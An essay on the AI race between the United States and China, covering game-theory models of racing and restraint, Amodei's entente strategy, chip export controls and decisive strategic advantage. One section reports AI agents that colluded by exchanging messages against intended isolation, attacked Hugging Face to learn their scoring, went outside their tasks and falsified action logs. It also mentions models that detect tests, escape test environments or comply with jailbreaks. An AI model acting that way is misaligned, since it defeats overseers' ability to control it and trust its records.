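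If a few months' lead at the frontier is worth little, slowing down sacrifices little. That removes the main objection to it, but people who hold this view often see little need to slow down. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, society's ability to absorb harm, and think that drastic measures against superintelligence would do damage if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Restraint appeals most to people who combine the two framings and believe that frontier AI is very dangerous but that having it first confers little power.

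### General-purpose until it automates research

AI could also be a general-purpose technology like electricity for some years and then become more like a superweapon. While people do most AI research, a rival can catch up by reading papers, hiring researchers or stealing secrets. If AI did the research, the leader's progress would depend mainly on its own AI, and a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that one side can break away only with a breakthrough it can defend, such as AI that improves itself better and faster than people could, and that a lead on that scale is unlikely.

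*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND Corporation study, models the question with two competing economies. The model tracks the gap between leader and follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they have deployed it and how much hardware they own. Better AI leads to wider deployment, from which the leader learns how to improve its AI and earns money for more hardware. Meanwhile, technology leaks to the follower, and neither side can expand as fast as it would like. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions and found two broad outcomes. Either the follower catches up, or the feedback becomes so strong that even a modest lead grows into extreme economic dominance.

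In the model, self-improving AI is enough to give one country a permanent lead, but deployment and reinvestment can do so without any self-improvement. This could happen while AI still resembled a general-purpose technology like electricity, and the leader might be the country that spread AI best. The follower does much better if it acts while the gap is small. It has some chance of stopping a lead built on deployment, but little chance of stopping self-improvement once that is under way. These results assume that AGI can fully replace human labour, works reliably and stays under control. The first assumption removes the shortage of skilled people that Ding's theory depends on, so the model cannot disprove that theory for AI that still needs skilled people.

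A government that accepted this mixed view could compete on adoption now and save its hardest bargaining for automated research. Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI that improves itself would fit that approach. But it would be hard to tell when the change had come. In November, Kapoor and colleagues reported that agents could not yet do open-ended research. The same month, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping. Both can be true, because AI can speed up research a great deal before it can do all of it. The change would then be gradual, and because the developer would keep its best evidence secret, a rival could easily notice too late.

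## How the danger of losing control changes the payoffs of racing

Many supporters of racing say that a country has no choice. They argue that both governments might prefer a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, but each would do better by building it while the other held back, so both end up building it. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions like these, can be used to test that argument. Whether it holds depends largely on how likely the winner is to lose control of what it has built.

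The situation in this argument is a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) traces the game to work at RAND in 1950. The police question two suspects in separate rooms. Each suspect gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, whether or not the other talks, but both do better if both stay silent than if both talk. Even a sincere promise of silence doesn't help, because a suspect who believes it still gains by talking.

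In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Half a stag is worth more than a hare, so each hunter should go after the stag if they expect the other to do the same, and after a hare otherwise. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares separately are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither hunter gains by changing plans alone. To hunt the stag, each must be confident enough that the other will too.

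### A worked example

Suppose two countries each value winning the race at 1, a rival's win at 0.2, mutual restraint at 0.7 and a catastrophe at 0. A country that races alone wins. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so a race that avoids catastrophe is worth (1 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.6 to each on average.

Each payoff is one of these values multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. If that chance is 95% when one country races and 90% when both do, racing alone is worth 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. Holding back while the rival races is worth 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, and a race between the two is worth 0.90 × 0.6 = 0.54. The table repeats the calculation for higher risks.

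| Risk of catastrophe if one races / both race | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back while rival races | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 10% | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.54 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 40% / 50% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.30 | Stag hunt |
| 60% / 90% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.06 | Restraint always best |

If the risk of losing control is 5% when one country races and 10% when both do, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. It has a payoff of 0.95 against 0.70 if the rival holds back, and 0.54 against 0.19 if the rival races. At risks of 40% and 50%, a country should hold back if it expects its rival to hold back (0.70 against 0.60) and race if it expects its rival to race (0.30 against 0.12). At 60% and 90%, it should hold back in either case, though the difference is tiny if the rival races.

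A stag hunt can still end in a race. If the risks are 40% and 50%, a country does 0.10 better by holding back than by racing when its rival also holds back, but 0.18 worse when the rival races. It should therefore hold back only if it is at least 64% sure that the rival will too. Avoiding a race also requires both governments to take the danger seriously. If one believes the risks are 5% and 10%, it will race whatever its rival does, and a rival that believes they are 40% and 50% will expect this and race too.

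These values are invented, and the risk threshold depends heavily on them. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint, which in this example happens when the risk is above 30%. The threshold would be 10% if mutual restraint were worth 0.9, and 50% if it were worth 0.5. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, uses nearly the same model but measures payoffs relative to a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. By that measure, the example above treats catastrophe as only 2.3 times as bad as winning is good, which many people would find far too low. But one reader of the essay pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might put an enormous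 personal value on building it soon.

How a government values a rival's win matters most when the risks are extreme. If it considers that outcome as bad as catastrophe, with a payoff of 0, it gets nothing by holding back while the rival races, so it should race unless catastrophe is certain. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control, much as some people in the Cold War thought it "better dead than Red".

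### Why competitors cut corners

In the worked example, a country either races or holds back. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) instead assume that every team races, and ask how careful each will be.

Their model has *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity and runs from 0 to 1. When *µ* is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

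Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by about *ε/µ*, and winning is worth *s × e* more to it than losing. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/*n*. The expected gain and loss are equal when *s = µ/(en)*, and if that value exceeds 1, the teams take full precautions.

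The formula shows why enmity and extra teams are dangerous. The more a team fears a rival's success, the more risk it will take to prevent it. With more teams in the race, each is less likely to win, so its shortcuts are less likely to matter and it has less reason to avoid them. If *µ* is 2 and enmity is at its maximum, two teams take full precautions, but with five teams the chance of disaster is 60%.

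Surprisingly, information about capability can raise the risk of disaster. With *µ* at 2, two fully hostile teams face no risk if they know nothing about anyone's capability, a 33% risk if each knows its own, and a 42% risk if each knows both teams' capabilities. A team that learns it is weak can win only by taking risks, and when the teams know each other's capability, a leader with a close rival has to take risks too. Halving the enmity lowers the 42% risk to 23%. Adding teams can reduce the risk, however, if capability matters a lot and teams know only their own, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took large risks.

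This finding is awkward for people who want AI companies and governments to be more open with each other. However, the model doesn't allow teams to agree to stop, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust such an agreement needs. Also, the only information that raises the risk in the model is how close a team is to superintelligence, and a government could show its rival that it had kept a promise without revealing that.

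### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Abraham and colleagues compare the temptation to race with the shared harm from speeding up. The temptation is the extra chance of winning that a country gets by speeding up, multiplied by how much better it is to be first than second. If speeding up raises the chance from 50% to 80%, and being first is worth 10 units more, the temptation is 3 units. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared harm is less than that, and in a stag hunt if it is more. The model assumes that the harm is the same whether one country speeds up or both do. A country whose rival is racing therefore gains nothing by holding back, and the model has no equivalent of the 60% and 90% in the worked example.

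In a version of the game with repeated rounds, a country can punish cheating by speeding up later. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. If AGI seems imminent, a country that cheats may win before anybody can punish it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, finds that cumulative risks such as misalignment and misuse could create conditions for cooperation.

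Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe has to be before a moratorium on superintelligence serves each country's own interest. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas imply that both will race if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the countries are in a stag hunt, in which a mutual pause is stable but each should race if it expects the other to. Above about 8.9 times, each should pause even if the other races.

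Both thresholds fall if winning is worth less or depends more on luck. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the uncertainty about who will win doubles, they drop to about 0.8 and 2.2, because haste gives a smaller advantage. When one country is well ahead, there is a range in which the leader pauses out of fear of catastrophe and the laggard races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion", and it is a serious problem for anyone hoping that a cautious leader will inspire its rival to be cautious.

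The model assumes, in a moratorium's favor, that a pause makes superintelligence completely safe and that one of the two countries still wins the race to build it. A pause would be worth less if it didn't make superintelligence safer or if it never ended. The 15% risk is also a judgement. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

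Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging, which would make a moratorium more likely. Most of their evidence, such as Biden's executive order and the Bletchley declaration, dates from 2023 and 2024. Trump had repealed the order more than a year before their paper appeared, so the trend is less steady than they suggest. They are more cautious in *The Selfish Moratorium*, their essay about the paper, where they treat it as a separate question whether the conditions for a moratorium now hold. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe.

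### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

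A decisive advantage would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman identify three ways the project might avoid an attack. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing. The project might stay secret, but a rival would probably notice the data centres and the electricity they used. Or the rival might expect to win, which implies a close race with no time to spare for safety. Good security would stop the rival from keeping up by stealing the research, but that would give it more reason to attack.

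Katzke and Futerman then argue that a country would probably gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved too quickly for anyone to catch up, and that safety methods are most likely to fail at that speed. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the state that built it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have enormous power over their own country.

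Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. A country should then hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will, compared with 64% in the worked example. This low threshold is why they think even quite imperfect verification would be enough, but the conclusion depends on mutual restraint being five times as good as racing alone.

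They also go too far in suggesting that any non-negligible danger would make a country hold back if its rival did. In the worked example, the risk of catastrophe is 5%, which is not negligible, yet racing alone is still worth more than mutual restraint. Their assumption that states care mainly about survival mostly resolves this problem. A country that only wants to be safe gains little by winning if its rival is holding back, so even a small risk should deter it from racing. The argument is much weaker for a government that wants dominance for its own sake, as the Trump administration sometimes seems to.

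Katzke and Futerman concede that racing can be rational for a country that expects its rival to race. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States thinks a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control, it should build its own. They answer that credible restraint by China would remove the 20% chance.

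Rendall and colleagues base their case against racing on three risks: being overtaken, war and loss of control. They are less confident than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Still, the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to turn into a war. If warfare speeds up, a country falling behind might let AI make nuclear decisions, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a launch.

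Rendall and colleagues argue that a race takes time and money away from safety research, encourages secrecy, and may leave the outcome to whoever is least cautious. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Leonard Dung co-wrote both this paper and the one by Roussel and colleagues, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

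The risks of war and loss of control lower the payoff of racing, and so favour restraint. The risk of being overtaken is a reason not to start a race that a country might lose, but it becomes the main reason to join once a rival is racing.

### The evidence from Hugging Face

The best recent evidence on misalignment comes from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spend six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) noted that earlier accounts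 had mentioned only one or two agents.

Many of the agents were working on test problems that, by mistake, had no solution. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated system would score them. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the records the investigators assessed contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale.

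METR acknowledges that its inquiry had limits. It covered roughly one week and left out earlier incidents. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents that were often unreliable. One of those agents had taken part in the hack, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The investigators don't think it deceived them, but they cannot confirm this. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the text marks any removal important to its conclusions.

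The attack is weak evidence that a superintelligence would try to take over, because the agents were pursuing a good score and showed no sign of seeking power over people. It is much better evidence that AI agents can knowingly break rules, and help one another do it, to get a high score. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, told Axios that relying only on more secure testing environments is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. Rendall and colleagues add that leading models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour, which makes good test results less reassuring.

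Nobody can turn this into a probability for the worked example, but it makes a near-zero estimate of the risk harder to defend, at least for a country that builds much more capable agents with today's methods.

### Tractable alignment and careful leaders

One reply to the case against racing is that researchers may solve alignment. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, and thinks that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In the worked example, cutting the risks from 40% and 50% to 5% and 10% raises the value of a two-sided race from 0.30 to 0.54. This makes everybody better off and a deal less necessary, but it also turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, so a deal would be harder to keep. But Amodei's optimism depends on having the extra time, so it supports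 pacing more than racing.

Another reply is that if somebody is going to build superintelligence, it should be somebody careful. Suppose a careless country racing alone has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. When a careful country joins the race, the added haste raises the risk to 50% if the careless country wins, but the risk is only 10% if the careful one wins. With even odds of winning, the overall risk is 30%, so by racing the careful country has made the world safer and raised its own payoff from 0.12 to 0.50.

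Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this reply some support. When the teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to complete safety. To win, the follower would have to cut its safety below the leader's by at least the size of the lead. Once that is too risky to be worthwhile, the follower stops trying and the leader doesn't need to cut any more corners. The leader therefore takes more precautions when its lead is larger or enmity is lower, and very few when it has a narrow lead over a bitter rival.

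The calculation also depends on the leader being careful in practice, but models from two of the leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have already broken out of their test environments. It also assumes that the careless country will race whatever others do, which is disputed in China's case. If the careless country would have held back, a careful country that starts racing raises the risk from zero to at least 5%, and higher if the careless country joins in.

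## The entente strategy of a democratic coalition

Supporters of the entente strategy want the careful leader in AI to be a coalition of democracies. Dario Amodei gave the best-known version in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about what AI could do for medicine, poverty and mental health. Only a few sentences describe the plan. The physicist Max Tegmark attacked it within days in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024), which quotes most of those sentences.

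### The plan

The coalition first secures its own supply of chips and the machines that make them. It rapidly increases the size of the models it trains, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to the same chips and machines. If this works, democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, though Amodei acknowledges that it may be temporary.

The coalition then uses its AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot is a share of AI's benefits for any country that supports the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. As more countries accept, the coalition's worst adversaries become isolated, until they are better off accepting the same bargain and agreeing to "give up competing with democracies". Amodei hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

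Amodei compared the coalition's offer to share AI's benefits with Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology. That precedent is mixed, since India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. A country given a powerful model for medical research could likewise use it for other purposes, unless the coalition kept the model on its own computers.

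### RAND and Aschenbrenner

Amodei took the name "entente" from a paper that the RAND Corporation was then preparing. He has stayed connected to RAND, and his 2026 essay on AI policy thanks Jason Matheny, who became its president in 2022. But RAND's researchers don't share a single strategy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should focus on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whoever is ahead, and explicitly reject winning the race as the goal.

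Leopold Aschenbrenner had proposed a plan similar to Amodei's four months earlier. In *Situational Awareness*, a small group of democracies would build superintelligence together under a pact like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it without each other's consent. A much wider group, including non-democracies, would get the peaceful benefits in return for not building superintelligence. Once it was clear that the United States would win the race, it would offer China a deal too, and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

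That promise is the main difference between the two plans. China's leaders could accept Aschenbrenner's terms and stay in power, whereas Amodei's terms tied the benefits to promoting democracy. Aschenbrenner's deal is therefore easier to strike, but it would leave more than a billion people under a government that could use AI to repress them.

Both plans depend on five premises: democracies get a lead and keep it, their AI stays under control, the lead gives them leverage, rivals settle instead of fighting, and the coalition holds together.

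### Export controls and the lead

Export controls are the main tool for keeping the lead. The United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China as early as 2019, before the 2022 limits on AI chips, according to the think tank CNAS (2025). The controls can work because the supply of advanced chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that print their finest details.

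Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that the controls have been very successful. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It reports that executives at leading Chinese AI companies name the shortage of compute as a chief constraint. The executives' statements are better evidence than Anthropic's opinion, because Anthropic competes with their companies and gains if they cannot buy chips.

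Chinese models are only months behind American ones despite the export controls. Anthropic says this is because Chinese companies get around them. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which was possible because the law covered selling a chip but not renting time on it. Chinese companies also train their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. Anthropic thinks that closing these routes could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

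This explanation is plausible but hard to refute, since a large gap would count as evidence that the controls work and a small gap as evidence that they leak. A better test is what happens to the gap after Washington closes a leak, which it has only just tried to do.

The Trump administration was loosening export controls on chips for most of 2025 and 2026. The Commerce Department blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier limits, but Trump dropped the ban after Jensen Huang lobbied him in person, according to Phenomenal World (2025). In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if it paid the United States 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

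Huang argues that China should depend on American chips, and that restrictions could hand Huawei a protected market (EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports the second point). Nvidia wants the sales, but the argument has some force. Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in its own chip industry years before the controls began. Even so, the controls may well have sped up that effort by sending Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia.

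In November 2026 the United States tightened its chip policy again. On the 16th the Commerce Department issued a rule on renting chips abroad. Overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies with headquarters in China have 90 days to get an American licence, and risk losing future chips if they continue without one. The next day Nvidia said it had stopped shipping its licensed H200-generation chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. It gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

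The new rule may still have a loophole, because it exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies (AsiaOne, *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia*, 2026). Alibaba is an online retailer and ByteDance created TikTok, so the rule's reach depends largely on how officials interpret the exemption.

Enforcement has been weak too. In early 2025 the Commerce Department said it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on global chip sales and would replace it, but it did not do so until November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies use. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny for possibly diverting chips to China, but that the Commerce Department had not done it. Megaspeed says it obeys the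 law, and Huang has told Congress he doesn't believe it diverted any chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*).

CNBC expects tighter access to chips and limits on distillation to widen the gap between the best American and Chinese models through 2027. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes an industry expert who agrees that the gap "could persist for quite some time". Another analyst told the newspaper that Huawei's chips can already handle many of the tasks involved in running a trained model. The controls therefore hold back the training of new models more than the use of existing ones. That suits a strategy that depends on having the best model, but it would matter much less if AI's power comes mainly from its wide use across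 the economy.

Democracies have a lead and could probably extend it, but only if the US government still wants to. Asked about the split in his administration, Trump said one side wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup", and that both views were acceptable.

### Tegmark's suicide race

Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks a lead is worthless if nobody can control what it produces. He argues that the entente is what he calls a suicide race, in which both sides lose everything as soon as either one finishes, unlike an arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser. His reasons are that AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it, and that a Western sprint "virtually guarantees" that China will sprint too and that both will neglect safety.

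Tegmark says that much of what companies call alignment trains a model not to say harmful things, which may leave its aims unchanged. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He argues that a company has no good reason to keep such a plan secret, because if it loses the race, it will want the winner's AI to be under control. Evan Hubinger admitted that Anthropic still had no such plan in September 2026.

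Tegmark is less convincing about China. The US government has openly sought dominance since 2025, but this has not clearly drawn China into a race for superintelligence, so his phrase "virtually guarantees" is too strong.

Amodei replies in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the alternative could be just as terrible. Today's dictators need people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. A dictator with powerful AI would not need them, and Amodei fears a global totalitarian state that nobody could overthrow. He thinks China's Communist Party has the clearest path to one. He says he sees no way to stop the autocracies except to arm democracies with these tools, but he wants this done only "carefully and within limits" because he worries that democracies could turn them on their own citizens.

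A reader of Tegmark's essay suggested that the real disagreement may be over which outcome is more likely. In that reader's view, Amodei probably thinks lasting dictatorship is much more likely than loss of control, while many people who worry about AI think the reverse. If the two outcomes are equally bad and racing raises the chance of losing control from 10% to 20%, racing is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of lasting dictatorship by more than 10 percentage points. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much racing would change either risk.

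Anthropic adds that a comfortable lead would give companies more time for safety, and that American companies are more careful. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When the US government's test centre used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence about misuse but weak evidence about whether a model would pursue aims of its own, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American.

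Tegmark would rather have countries build "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that do specific jobs, such as driving cars or finding drugs. Each government would set safety standards, as it does for medicines, and nobody could build AGI until they could show in numbers that it was safe. For comparison, he puts the permitted risk of a reactor meltdown below 0.0001% a year. The United States and China would each do this for their own protection, and then press other countries to follow.

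The plan is attractive if both governments agree with Tegmark about the danger of AGI. A government that thinks the risk is small, or that its rival is cheating, would still want to build it. Tools and AGI have also become harder to tell apart since 2024, because companies now sell general-purpose agents that can do a day's work on their own.

### Leverage, and whether a rival would settle

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. But even the lead Anthropic hopes for is much shorter, at 12 to 24 months. Unless AI speeds up research so much that a shorter lead gives the same advantage, the coalition would be bargaining with a rival that has nuclear weapons and expects to catch up soon.

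The United States could also easily use its leverage for something other than AI safety. Anthropic wants to use a lead to influence how China handles AI safety, but when Trump relaxed the export rules for Nvidia's H200 chips after a summit with Xi Jinping, the United States got a share of Nvidia's revenue.

Amodei's "eternal 1991" assumes that a rival that can't win will give up peacefully. The Soviet Union did, more or less, but after four decades and largely because of problems at home. Japan is a worrying counterexample. The United States cut off its oil in the summer of 1941, and Japan's leaders, who expected to grow weaker every month, attacked Pearl Harbor that December. China has been under US chip controls since 2022 and hasn't gone to war over them, and both countries now have nuclear weapons, which makes an attack much riskier. Nobody knows whether China would remain restrained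 if its leaders thought it was about to fall behind for good.

The June 2026 version requires coalition members to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. Democracies can reasonably ask this of each other, but the Chinese Communist Party would have to give up tools it uses to stay in power, so it is hard to imagine its current leadership joining. Amodei seems to recognise this. He still hopes the whole world will eventually join, but argues that if it doesn't, the coalition will be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stay outside. The strategy would then depend on rivals tolerating containment rather than agreeing to a settlement.

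### What Amodei changed in September 2026

When Amodei called for pacing, he abandoned one step of the original plan, which was to scale quickly. In doing so, he conceded a good part of Tegmark's argument about control.

Amodei also changed the order of the steps. Under the 2024 plan, the coalition would offer adversaries a deal once they were isolated. In January 2026 he still called himself "a skeptic about most kinds of international cooperation on AI", with a possible exception for biological weapons. By September he wanted democracies to seek coordination with authoritarian governments on pacing as far as possible, and said the steps didn't have to happen strictly in order.

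The goal of a democratic lead remained. In December, Amodei still said that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes. Chip controls are arguably more important to the new plan than to the old one, because until there is an agreement, they are the main way to slow China while the coalition slows itself.

### Partners or customers

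On paper, the coalition Amodei proposes is an alliance of equals. Its members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely, defend each other against hostile AI and keep full authority over their own affairs.

The closest thing to such a coalition so far is Pax Silica, a declaration on AI supply chains that the US State Department launched in December 2025. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia and Singapore were among the first to sign, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies, joined a month later. Members promise to cooperate, but the declaration gives them no right to American chips and no say over American models.

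Washington's chip rules suggest a less flattering view of its friends. The Biden rule of January 2025 capped chip sales to most of the world, including Poland, a NATO ally. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule of November 2026 requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because the Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that the chips will end up elsewhere. Singapore had signed Pax Silica less than a year earlier. The smuggling problem is real, but American companies that run data centres in those five countries are exempt, so a Brazilian company now needs Washington's permission to buy chips that an American competitor in the same city can import freely.

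In the 2028 scenario Anthropic hopes for, allies are mainly suppliers and buyers. Every leading AI company is American, and the rest of the world runs on American AI. Allied countries would still get better medicine and stronger cyber defences, but they would depend on a foreign government for something that Amodei compares to nuclear weapons. Britain has been in a similar position before. In 1946, three years after the Quebec Agreement, Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear research, and Britain went on to build its own bomb.

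Countries outside the coalition have a different complaint. A commentary from the Toda Peace Institute argues that if frontier AI is as dangerous as Amodei says, its governance must extend beyond the coalition, and calls for the United Nations to start work on verification. Current Affairs objects to dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, given how the United States has used its own military power. Amodei can answer that the coalition is open to new members, but the founders would already have written the rules by the time most of them joined.

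Allies have some power, though, because American export controls would have large gaps without them. Japan and the Netherlands agreed to restrict exports of chipmaking machines in 2023, after months of American pressure. Amodei supports the MATCH bill in Congress, which would press allies to follow American limits more closely. The Dutch government has to weigh that pressure against ASML's lost sales, and it has seen Washington ban a chip, allow it and then allow a better one in exchange for 25% of the sales. If the next summit goes well, Nvidia could be selling in China again while ASML's sales there are still restricted.

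## What a state could do with a decisive lead

The entente strategy assumes that a big enough lead in AI will give democracies power over their rivals. The largest such lead is what Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which lets its holder dominate the world. That requires much more than being the best. Nvidia's commercial lead in AI chips doesn't let it disarm anyone. The coalition that crushed Iraq in 1991 had an overwhelming military lead, but it could not have done the same to a nuclear power. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination also takes more than the power to destroy, because the holder may itself need to be safe from attack.

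Govind Pimpale proposes a more practical test in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. A state passes if it can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it keeps advancing, and if it might plausibly be willing to do so. Bostrom treats willingness separately, but Pimpale includes it because a weapon its owner would never use gives little power over anybody. For example, no democracy would release a plague that kills 99% of humanity, though a terrorist group might.

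### Five endgames

The most ambitious goal is permanent supremacy, in which the leader keeps every other country weaker for good. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that the leader might demand tribute or annex large parts of the globe. It would have to disarm its nuclear rivals or shield itself from them, and then detect any attempt to catch up. Few people openly recommend this, though Amodei's "eternal 1991" comes fairly close, except that a coalition would lead instead of a single state. The losing states would have a strong incentive to attack early. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes a scenario in which rivals discover the leader's project just in time, and the leader offers the other nuclear powers token concessions so that they gain more by not attacking.

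A leader could also forcibly stop other governments from building comparable AI but otherwise leave them alone. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "pivotal act" for using an aligned AI to halt all competing projects. The leader would have to find and disable data centres worldwide, and keep finding new ones. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, considers a milder version but does not recommend it. Under this "Plan B", as Zvi Mowshowitz describes it in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the United States would try to sabotage rival projects to buy time. China would probably hide its computers and sabotage American ones in return.

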